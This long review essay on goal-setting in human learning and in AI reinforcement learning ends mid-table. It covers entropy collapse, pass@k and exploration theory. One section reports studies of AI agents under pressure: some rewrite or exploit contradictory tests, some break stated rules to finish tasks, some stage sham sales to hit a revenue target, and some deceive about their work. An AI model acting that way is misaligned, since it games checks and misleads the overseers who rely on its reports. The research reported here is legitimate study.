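Interventions provide better evidence. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that limit the small share of token updates that lower entropy most. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, these methods outperformed GRPO on average by 2.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

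Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Under GRPO, their model's entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the fall in the first 50 steps. Their method estimates how much each token update would raise or lower entropy, then scales the updates so that the two effects balance. If the updates that lower entropy add up to 3 and those that raise it add up to 1, the method halves the first group and increases the second by half, so that both total 1.5. In tests with two base models and six sets of mathematics problems, it did better than the methods they compared it with.

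Preventing the collapse can thus improve results without changing the pass-or-fail reward. The predicted ceiling applies to a particular training algorithm, and a different one can raise it.

### A reward for results leaves the method open

One argument for pass-or-fail rewards is that they leave a model free to choose how it reaches an answer. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in 2025, it rewarded correct final answers and a required format but did not score the reasoning itself. It also skipped the usual first stage of imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek argued that human examples might restrict what the model explored, while a reward for results would let it develop its own strategies. During training, the model began to write longer answers and to check and revise its work.

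This is a good argument against rewarding prescribed steps, which can limit a system to the designer's idea of a solution. But letting a model use any method doesn't encourage it to try many. The students whose goal was a 21 percent market share were also free to choose their strategies. Yue and colleagues add that base models already wrote some long answers in which they reflected on their own work, so training may have made this behaviour common rather than created it.

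*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, challenges this view more directly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model outperformed its starting model on many pass@k tests, including on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The researchers concluded that long enough training can produce new strategies.

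Besides training for longer, ProRL used varied problems and took steps to keep entropy from collapsing. It also penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The result shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a small model solves, but not that simply continuing an ordinary training run would do so.

Continuing an ordinary training run can narrow a model further. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on the same mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, its average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

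Chen and colleagues disagree with Yue and colleagues about what a falling pass@256 means. Chen's group tracked individual problems and found that the trained model solved some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. It also stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. Chance alone would produce some of these gains and losses, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

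Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems for which all eight of its sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating on problems it solved more often lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with how often it solved them. GRPO cannot learn from a problem when all the sampled answers are wrong, but Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, which apparently let training steer the model away from them without a correct answer for comparison. Training on a fixed reward can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves, but most updates in standard practice come from problems it can already solve.

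### Which uncertainty disappears?

Falling entropy can also be a sign that a model is making fewer mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, using two correct methods equally often, and when it fails it makes one of eight equally common mistakes. Its entropy is

1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 3 bits.

The first 1 is the uncertainty about whether the model succeeds, the second term is its choice between correct methods, and the third is the variety of its mistakes. If training eliminates the mistakes and keeps both methods, entropy falls to 1 bit without losing useful variety. If training also eliminates one method, entropy falls to zero.

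In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) used this distinction to compare six training methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Failed answers generally had more uncertainty per token than successful ones, even among answers to the same problem. Ranking the methods by entropy did not predict which would produce the most accurate model.

The researchers also sorted correct answers by solution strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives less weight to rare ones. If a model uses two strategies equally often, its effective number is 2. If it uses one of them 90 percent of the time, the number falls to about 1.4. The table shows some results for the larger model. EP-GRPO and GTPO are variants of GRPO that control entropy in different ways.

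| Training | Accuracy with one answer | pass@64 | Effective number of strategies, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as the other trained models, but it had the narrowest range of strategies and the lowest pass@64.

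Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report a result lost some variety in its correct strategies, though one of the smaller models kept 99.9 percent. The study therefore partly supports both sides, since much of the lost entropy may have been uncertainty about wrong answers, but training usually reduced the variety of correct ones too. The researchers ran each method only once per model size, and both models came from the same family, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

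### Counting every solution

On most mathematics problems, nobody knows how many correct solutions exist. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used a number puzzle called Countdown, for which a computer can list every solution. The player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, solutions include 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5.

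The researchers studied two training runs on different versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One used GRPO, and the other used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. They sampled 320 answers to each test puzzle and measured what share of all possible solutions appeared.

| Training run and stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
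|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, the model first found more solutions and then fewer. At the end of the run, it solved fewer puzzles in 256 attempts than at step 50 but more than before training, so the conclusion depends on which starting point is used. Part of the early increase has little to do with reasoning, because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3 percent of its answers in the required format.

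Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had forgotten how to carry out the missing solutions or no longer started them. They gave the PPO-trained model the first number and operation of a solution it seldom tried, such as "4 ×", and let it finish. It completed a solution with that opening 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when it chose its own start. Earlier in training, it had succeeded 11.3 percent of the time with the same help.

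So the model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. Blending part of the late model's network with the version from step 50 reversed some of the loss. The blended model found 37 percent more solutions, with no drop in pass@1.

Countdown is a simple puzzle, and longer problems give a model more steps where it can make a mistake. Zhou and Li found the same narrowing of first steps in models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, but on these problems the later steps also became an obstacle.

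### The same reward with a different training method

A pass-or-fail reward inevitably narrows a model only if every method that trains on it does so. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which use the same reward differently. An evolution strategy makes several copies of a model and adds small random changes to each copy's parameters. It scores each copy's answers, then moves the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

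GRPO searches by sampling different answers from one model, while an evolution strategy searches among slightly different models. The researchers gave both methods the same amount of computation. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on six tasks. They then trained a fourth on harder problems and tested it on mathematics competitions and a similar benchmark.

| Model | Base: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 | Evolution strategy: pass@1 / pass@32 |
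|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion, harder training | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

After the easier training, GRPO models scored below their base versions on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. After the harder training, GRPO's average pass@32 was slightly above the base model's. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that updates on already solvable problems cause much of the decline, although the easier and harder training also used different models.

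The evolution strategy had the highest average pass@32 for all four models, but it improved pass@1 less than GRPO did and slightly lowered pass@1 for the largest model. Most of the pass@32 differences are only one to three percentage points. Still, the pattern is evidence that the search method, as well as the reward, affects how much a model narrows.

Wang and colleagues changed how GRPO handles failed answers. At each point in a failed answer, their anchored method moves some probability back towards the base model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the wrong token. Training can still make a successful method much more likely, but a failure shifts some probability towards alternatives that were likely before training.

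With Llama 3.2, GRPO raised average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks from 18.8 to 25.1 percent, but success with many attempts fell from 55.1 to 43.8 percent. "Many" here means 256 attempts on three benchmarks and 16 on the other two. The anchored method scored 25.5 percent on pass@1 and 47.1 percent with many attempts, so it recovered less than a third of the loss. With a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, GRPO reduced success with many attempts only from 77.0 to 76.6 percent. The anchored method raised it to 78.1 percent and also had the best pass@1. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem changes the score on that benchmark by more than three points.

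Narrowing varies greatly between models, and a method that prevents it in one may only reduce it in another. Penalising a model for drifting from its base version, a common precaution, has also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that it improved success over many attempts for two of three models and reduced it for the third, while Yue and colleagues found that it substantially lowered pass@128.

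### Training for pass@k

If success across many attempts matters, developers can reward a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. One simple way is to give a group of k answers a shared reward of 1 if any of them passes. A wrong answer then doesn't lower the reward as long as another passes, much as early failures didn't lower pay for people at the lemonade stand whose pay depended only on later profits.

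Chen and colleagues give a formula for how this changes the value of progress. A small improvement in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. For problem A in the earlier example, with a success rate of 30 percent, this factor is 0.66 when k is 8. For problem B, at 5 percent, it is 5.59. Training for pass@8 therefore values progress on B more than eight times as highly as equal progress on A, whereas training for pass@1 values them equally.

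When k is large, further progress on a problem barely raises pass@k once the model solves it occasionally. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5 percent and the estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 100 percent. That estimate can be too high. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent produces at least one correct answer in eight about 8 percent of the time, and its pass@256 is 92 percent. Chen and colleagues developed a method that accounts for this uncertainty and directs training towards the problems where progress would most increase pass@k. It improved average pass@k over a wide range of k.

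However, the formula shows that training for pass@k changes how much weight each problem gets, but not how correct methods are weighted within a problem. A model that always solves problem A by method X scores as well as one that uses both X and Y. Training for pass@k can therefore keep problem B from being neglected, but it doesn't reward the model for keeping a second way of solving A.

Training on pass@k does not help a model find its first success on a very hard problem. In a 2025 paper cited by Chen and colleagues, Yu argues that pass@k is more useful for diagnosing exploration than as a training objective. Other approaches change the reward or entropy as training proceeds.

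### New mathematics from undisclosed training

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Leading laboratories have larger models, far more computing power and training methods that they largely keep secret. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

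No model could have copied that proof from its training data, because nobody had found one before. But the result doesn't settle the dispute about pass-or-fail rewards, because OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show how much of the success came from such a reward, from the model's earlier training or from a search through many attempts. The experiments on small open models show how standard training can narrow a model's range of solutions, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can discover.

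## Do language-model agents react to stated targets as people do?

Researchers can tell a language-model agent its goal in words, as Seijts and colleagues did with their students. (An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or placing orders.) But no study appears to have given agents a performance goal, a learning goal and a do-your-best goal on the same new, complex task. The existing evidence covers what models do when nobody sets them a goal and how they respond when researchers change part of an instruction. There is more evidence about cheating, which some agents do more often under pressure to reach a result.

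### What models do without an assigned goal

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people who had played an alchemy game in an earlier experiment. In each round, a player chose one of six potions to make and picked two or four ingredients in order. Each potion had a fixed recipe. A random guess had a 1 in 12 chance of matching a two-ingredient recipe and a 1 in 24 chance of matching a four-ingredient one. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players chose freely for 144 rounds. A surprise test then measured how many recipes they knew.

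Nobody told the players to learn all the recipes, and people earned nothing extra for doing so. Each model played a text version of the game 50 times. The table's last column gives the average entropy of players' choices as an effective number of potions, which would be 6 for a player who chose all the potions equally often.

| Player | Success in free rounds | Success in the test | Rounds repeating the previous potion | Effective number of potions |
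|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Centaur, trained to imitate people in experiments | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |

People gradually learned the recipes and then tended to rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and kept using it. Their median test score was 17 percent, which is what a player would get by knowing only one of the six recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in every run but rarely made it successfully. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as widely as people did and learned almost everything, so not all language models search narrowly.

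People also worked through possible recipes in a fixed order about 13 times on average, compared with fewer than four for any model. But this habit spares people from having to remember every failed attempt, and the models may have needed it less because they could see the full record of theirs.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's test score only to 32 percent, and GPT-5 then repeated its previous potion 98 percent of the time. Claude did much better when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, succeeding in 45 percent of free rounds. A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored 18 percent on the test when it played through a website like the one people had used, and it often repeated choices that had already failed.

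Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the instructions didn't specify what counted as doing well, and repeating a recipe that works is a reasonable way to play a game about making potions. The experiment shows that several models don't adopt learning as a goal of their own, but not whether they would learn all six recipes if told to, or whether a target number of successful potions would narrow their choices further. One variation prompted models to act like a student who wanted to "do your best", and GPT-5 scored 23 percent on the test. But this prompt also gave the model a new role, so it was not a clean test of a do-your-best goal.

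The models did have an assigned goal in a second game, to score as many points as possible by filling nets with one kind of seafood. Switching to another kind emptied the net but was sometimes worthwhile because the offers changed. People tend to switch too late in this game. The models differed from one another despite having the same goal. GPT-5 switched even later than people do, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30. Gemini and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people, while Centaur switched too early.

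### What happens when the wording changes

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how much information models gathered for different purposes. The models could measure the heights of blocks, but each measurement contained random error, so repeating it gave a better estimate. Every model took more measurements per block when its whole task was to report a height than when it needed the heights to build something. This is consistent with the idea that aiming for a result reduces learning, but the building tasks were also longer, and neither instruction named a level to reach. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, though they stayed well below what its measured abilities allowed.

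Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a learning goal in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. Telling agents to explore their surroundings before acting raised their success on three sets of tasks by about 2.6 percent on average. They also left complete solutions where agents would find them. On one set of tasks, a model saw the solution described in 98 percent of attempts but opened it in only 0.5 percent. On another set, the most effective prompt required agents to investigate every file they found before continuing, and it also gave the best results when no solution had been left. An agent might ignore a ready-made solution because using it looks like cheating, so the gain on the ordinary tasks is better evidence that exploring helps.

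Other instructions to explore had little effect. In an *EconEvals* (2025) experiment, agents learned that only their best action would count, so failed attempts carried no penalty. They did not consistently explore more, unlike the people at the lemonade stand who were not penalised for early failures. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), researchers asked agents analysing physics data to choose their most "unique" idea. In most runs, the agents chose the same kind of method, and results improved only slightly. An agent may treat a request for originality as a request for one particular answer, which is another reason to measure breadth across runs as well as within them.

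*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison between a target and an instruction to maximise. Six models chose in each round between stopping and three gambles, all of which lost money on average. Some prompts asked the model to set its own target balance, some told it to maximise its reward, and others did both or neither. Models went bankrupt in about 19 percent of games when they had no target, whether or not the prompt told them to maximise. When they set a target, they went bankrupt in about 36 percent of games, chose the riskiest gamble more often, and raised their target during nearly half of the games.

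A target can make risk attractive even in a losing game. Suppose a player has $100, wants $200, and has a 45 percent chance of doubling each stake and otherwise loses it. A player who bets everything at once reaches the target 45 percent of the time, while one who bets $10 at a time reaches it 12 percent of the time. A player who wants the highest average balance should not bet at all.

The increase in risk-taking resembles what Larrick, Heath and Wu found in people. But the models in the gambling experiment set their own targets, and most of the models were small or are now outdated. Risk-taking also differs from exploration, because a gamble may teach the player nothing.

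### An experiment with all three goals

A proper test would put agents in charge of a simulated company like the one the students ran. The simulation should be new, because models may have read about the old one during training. Each agent would get a performance goal, a learning goal or a do-your-best goal, worded like the students' goals. All three versions should give the same hints about what successful companies do, and none should threaten the agent.

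The researchers would also need to vary the difficulty of both numerical goals. They could run the do-your-best version first, then set market share targets that 90, 50, 10 and 0 percent of those runs had reached. They could set four targets for the number of strategies in the same way. As the bandit example showed, a target can narrow or widen search depending on its level, so a test at a single level could support either conclusion.

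With the do-your-best goal, this makes nine versions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, about the average advantage of learning goals in people, each version would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98 runs,

or nearly 900 for each model. But 98 runs of one model are not equivalent to 98 people. They show how that model reacts to one wording, so the experiment would also need many models and several paraphrases of each instruction.

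The researchers should measure search and results separately:

- the company's final market share
- how many different strategies the agent tried
- how much information it bought
- how often it changed one decision at a time, so that it could learn from the result
- how well it did afterwards in a market with different rules
- whether its final report was accurate

Researchers should count strategies from the agent's decisions rather than from its report, since an agent told to find six strategies may claim to have found six regardless of what it did. The report's accuracy also matters because a target can lead people to look for ways to appear successful.

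### Targets and cheating in people

Ordóñez and colleagues distinguish between using unethical methods to reach a goal and falsely reporting that it has been reached. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Employees at Bausch and Lomb, which had set earnings goals, reported sales that never took place.

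The best experimental evidence they cite is Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), which found that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their performance than people without one, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal.

Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful dosing and supervision. Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009) that the critics had relied on anecdotes and selective evidence. This is a fair objection to the company cases, which don't show how many firms set similar quotas without fraud. The critics also say that weak oversight, financial incentives and company culture contribute. The objection is weaker against the 2004 experiment, which compared people with and without a goal. However, the critics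 call it one of the few studies to look for a direct link between goals and cheating, so it is hard to say how much goals increase cheating in ordinary work.

### Agents with targets they cannot reach honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, so a model could pass the tests only by breaking its instructions. On tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed this way 76 percent of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54 percent of the time when the tests contradicted each other.

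On a set of shorter problems, the researchers also varied the prompt's wording. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85 percent of the time whether or not the prompt told them to pass all the tests. The stated target therefore doesn't seem to have caused most of the cheating. The models may have treated passing as the goal anyway, perhaps because of their training. When the prompt told them to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

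Later studies tested agents on the same tasks under weaker and stronger pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance indicator, such as a quota of patients for a medical trial, conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. One version of each scenario describes the desired result, and the other orders the agent to achieve it.

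*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. Its stronger version told agents not to stop until the work was fully done and sent them back to work if they stopped early. In *EAIR* (2026), agents dealing with simulated customers shared a $40 limit on compensation payments and faced mild or strong pressure to meet their performance indicators.

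| Study | Violations under weaker pressure | Violations under stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of 12 models | 29% | 34% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in an internal document | 32% | 44% |
| Lee and colleagues, rule stated by the user | 5% | 9% |
| *EAIR* | 70% | 87% |

The office tasks provide the strongest evidence that pressure to finish increases violations, because the researchers compared matched runs of 12 models. When an agent under stronger pressure broke a rule in a document, the rule had already appeared on its screen 98 percent of the time. In a sample of these cases, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. The agents saw the rule and put the task first, which differs from the blindness that Ordóñez and colleagues describe in people.

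The other comparisons are less clear. Three of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested broke rules slightly less often when ordered to achieve the result. Violation rates also varied far more between models, from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63 percent for Grok 4.20, than between the two wordings. With only 30 runs at each level of pressure, the difference in *EAIR* could be due to chance. Its agents met their service goal equally rarely at both levels, so the extra violations did not help them reach it.

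Pressure can also affect whether agents tell the truth about their work. *DecepEval* (2026) reports more deception under pressure than under neutral wording in all three of its tasks. But in *AgentDecept* (2026), pressure to perform produced relatively few cases of deception in several models. In most models, instructions that appeared to come from an authority produced the most cases. The number of tests differed between types of pressure, so these counts don't show which type is more dangerous.

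### A sales target in a simulated coffee trade

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) is the existing study closest to the proposed company experiment. Agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days, with instructions to maximise net income. The researchers saw no misconduct, and the evaluated agents never contacted their direct rival.

They then gave two rival firms a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had earned in that time without a target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one firm, and the researchers varied the model that ran the other. In 8 of 12 runs, the firms made sham sales to each other at inflated prices, which raised both firms' recorded revenue. This happened in every run with a second copy of GPT-6 Astra or with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but never with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target but refused to take part.

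This looks like the human pattern, but the researchers changed more than the target. They also told the agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, that only revenue mattered and that it could choose any method. Cheating had also become more useful. In the 90-day runs, the simulation revalued each firm's stock at the end, which removed most of the profit from sham sales. When agents had a net-income target instead of a revenue target, they made sham sales in 6 of 12 runs without this revaluation and in 1 of 12 with it. Much of the difference between maximising and having a target may therefore come from how useful cheating was.

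Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated sales. The agents then pursued the target in legitimate ways, such as selling below cost. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models end an impossible task by asking for human help can also reduce cheating. With this option, GPT-5's rate of cheating on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

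## When should training move from learning to performing?

Seijts and Latham advise managers to set a performance goal only once an employee has the knowledge to attain it. To follow this advice, a manager needs a way to tell when the employee knows enough. Designers of AI training face a similar decision when they choose how long a system should explore before concentrating on the best method it has found.

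### When do people know enough?

A target seems to become useful well before people have mastered a task. Kanfer and Ackerman's air traffic trainees who had studied the rules benefited from a target even though they scored below 50% on the written test. *Stage of task learning as a moderator of the goal-performance relationship* (1989) reports that specific, difficult goals led to better performance than do-your-best goals when set in the middle stages of learning, while people were still settling on strategies and habits.

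Few jobs have a written test of what people know. In *Working Harder, Working Smarter, or Doing Both*, a doctoral thesis on learning and performance goals, Woodwark (2015) adds that learning is rarely complete. Even an expert can find better methods, and a change in the market can make old ones useless.

When Woodwark wrote, nobody had used assigned goals to test the recommended sequence of a learning goal followed by a performance goal. The closest study, Miron-Spektor and Beenen's *Motivating creativity* (2015), had people develop products and looked at achievement goals, which concern mastery or showing ability. A learning goal affected how novel the products were through more flexible thinking, while a performance goal affected how useful they were through a desire to settle on an answer. The best time to switch may therefore depend on whether a project still needs new ideas or needs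 to make one of them work.

### Do two goals at once help or confuse?

A manager could avoid having to decide when to switch goals by setting a learning goal and a performance goal from the start. Woodwark describes an experiment by Masuda, Locke and Williams in which people did a moderately complex Excel task four times. People with both goals did better than people with only a learning goal, except when both goals were specific and difficult. However, everyone received a list of effective strategies, so they did not have to discover any.

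Woodwark tested combined goals in the mobile phone simulation, which does require finding strategies. Each of the 183 business students received one of six goals or combinations of goals. The specific performance goal was again a 21 percent market share. Woodwark raised the specific learning goal from six strategies to eight because 30 percent of students in a preliminary study had managed six. The averages below are adjusted for gender, degree programme and commitment to the goal.

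| Learning goal | Performance goal | Average final market share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight strategies | Do your best | 12.32% |
| Do your best | Do your best | 9.72% |
| None | 21 percent | 9.38% |
| Eight strategies | 21 percent | 8.32% |
| Do your best | 21 percent | 8.01% |
| Eight strategies | None | 7.50% |

Students with a specific learning goal and a vague performance goal did best, as Woodwark had predicted. They did significantly better than students with either goal alone and students with two specific goals. But the overall difference between the six groups fell just short of statistical significance, so the full ranking is uncertain.

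The learning goal on its own did no better than the 21 percent target. This is a notable failure to repeat the 2004 result, because Seijts supervised the thesis and it used the same simulation that had produced the large advantage for learning goals. Woodwark suggests that many students already knew useful strategies. They used 8.3 strategies on average, and may have been past the point where a learning goal helps.

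Students rated the combination of two specific goals clearer than the combination that produced the best results (6.07 versus 5.53 out of 7), so confusion doesn't explain why two specific goals worked badly. In Woodwark's earlier interviews, students with two specific goals tended to say the goals conflicted and to judge themselves harshly. Two demanding goals may compete for attention even when people understand both.

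Assigning a learning goal also didn't ensure that students concentrated on learning. After year 7, 16 of the 27 students with only a learning goal said they were focusing on market share, and four said they were focusing on strategies. In a 2011 study by Seijts and Latham that Woodwark cites, 75 percent of people set themselves a performance goal while committed to a learning goal. Employees may therefore start pursuing a performance goal before their manager assigns one.

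Students whose focus was different in years 2 and 13 finished with an average market share of 7.9 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the others. Changing focus may have disrupted their work, but poor results could also have led them to change focus.

*Working Smarter and Working Harder* (Richins, 2018) found more support for combining goals in an experiment with accounting students. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, people with both a learning goal and a performance goal performed significantly better than people with only one, and the performance goal did not appear to interfere with learning. Smaller goals along the way could also help people track their progress, but adding them to a learning goal did not improve performance in Seijts and Latham's 2001 scheduling study.

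### The price of committing

Suppose a company has two designs for its website. It could show them to visitors alternately, then permanently use the one that earned more. Researchers call this explore-then-commit. The company can set the length of the test in advance or stop once the results are clear enough.

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that even the best strategy of this kind eventually loses twice as much as the best strategy that never commits. They considered two options whose payoffs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages differ by Δ, which the learner does not know, and the learner makes T choices, its expected loss is roughly

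- (4 / Δ) × log T if it explores and then commits
- (2 / Δ) × log T if it keeps mixing in the best way.

With a difference of 0.5 and 10,000 choices, the first learner uses the worse option about 147 times and the second about 74 times.

A learner that commits to one option needs the extra tries because it can't reverse its choice. Committing to the wrong option would affect almost all T choices, so the learner has to reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1 in T. After n tries of each option, the measured difference between them has a variance of 2/n, and the learner needs about 4 log T / Δ² tries of each. A learner that keeps trying both options uses its preferred one most of the time and soon knows that option's average almost exactly. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the other option, whose measured average has a variance of 1/n after n tries, so half as many tries of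 it are enough.

If the learner knows Δ in advance, it loses about 4 log T / Δ with a test of fixed length, but only a quarter as much with a test that stops when the evidence is clear. Never committing halves the loss again. Most of the saving in this case comes from basing the time of the switch on the evidence instead of fixing it in advance.

This result assumes that the learner tries both options equally often before it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) notes that without this restriction, a learner that kept trying both options indefinitely would also count as exploring and then committing. According to *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020), adding more stages can remove the long-run disadvantage.

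The theory also counts every poor choice as a loss. That assumption fits an employee whose mistakes cost money. When developers train a system in a simulation, failed attempts use computing time but usually do no other harm, so the case for mixing from the start is weaker.

### Exploring before anyone chooses a reward

A long period of exploration makes most sense when nobody yet knows what the system will have to achieve. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for this situation. It has four steps:

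1. For each place and each moment in an attempt, train policies to be in that place at that moment as often as possible.
2. Choose among these policies at random, run them and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate where each action leads.
4. When someone supplies a reward, use these estimates to plan a policy for it, without further exploration.

The method can ignore places that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the reward a system can expect.

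Suppose an environment has S places and A actions, each attempt lasts H steps, and the reward for a step is at most 1. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the method can find a policy for any reward whose expected total is within ε of the best possible. It holds for any number of rewards, even if someone chooses them after seeing the earlier results. For small ε, the number of exploring attempts grows roughly as

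H⁵S²A / ε².

Jin and colleagues also proved that any method that explores for every possible reward needs at least about H²S²A / ε² attempts. Learning for one known reward takes about H²SA / ε², so exploring for every reward takes at least S times as many attempts, or about 100 times as many in a maze with 100 places. Exploring first could still save effort if designers later tried several hundred rewards, since they would otherwise have to collect new data for each one.

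The method needs fewer attempts if it has to prepare for only N possible rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for this case that needs a number of attempts that grows with the logarithm of N and only in proportion to S.

This approach makes it easy to decide when to switch, because a formula gives the number of attempts in advance. But the formula depends on the number of places in the environment, and it is practical only when there are few enough to list them all.

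### When training on total reward prevents exploration

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that training a system on its total reward can fail to teach it when to explore, although in principle it should, since early discoveries raise later rewards. They trained systems on many versions of a task and let each system remember its earlier attempts at the current version, so that it could learn how to explore a new one.

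In one task, a system moved through a dark room where hidden objects were worth between −4 and 2, with all values equally likely. Collecting a new object therefore lowered its reward by 1 on average. One in three objects had a positive value, averaging 1, so each new object added an average of 1/3 to every later attempt in which the system collected only the positive ones. Exploring raised total reward only if the system returned to the positive ones in more than three later attempts. An untrained system could not do this reliably, so exploring lowered its total reward and training taught it to stay still. Because it then found no objects, it could not learn to return to the positive ones.

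First-Explore trains two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. The exploiting policy is trained to get as much reward as possible in one attempt. The exploring policy is rewarded when its attempt helps the exploiting policy beat its previous best. After training, the researchers test how many exploring attempts should come before the exploiting ones and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

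| Task | First-Explore | Best system trained on total reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
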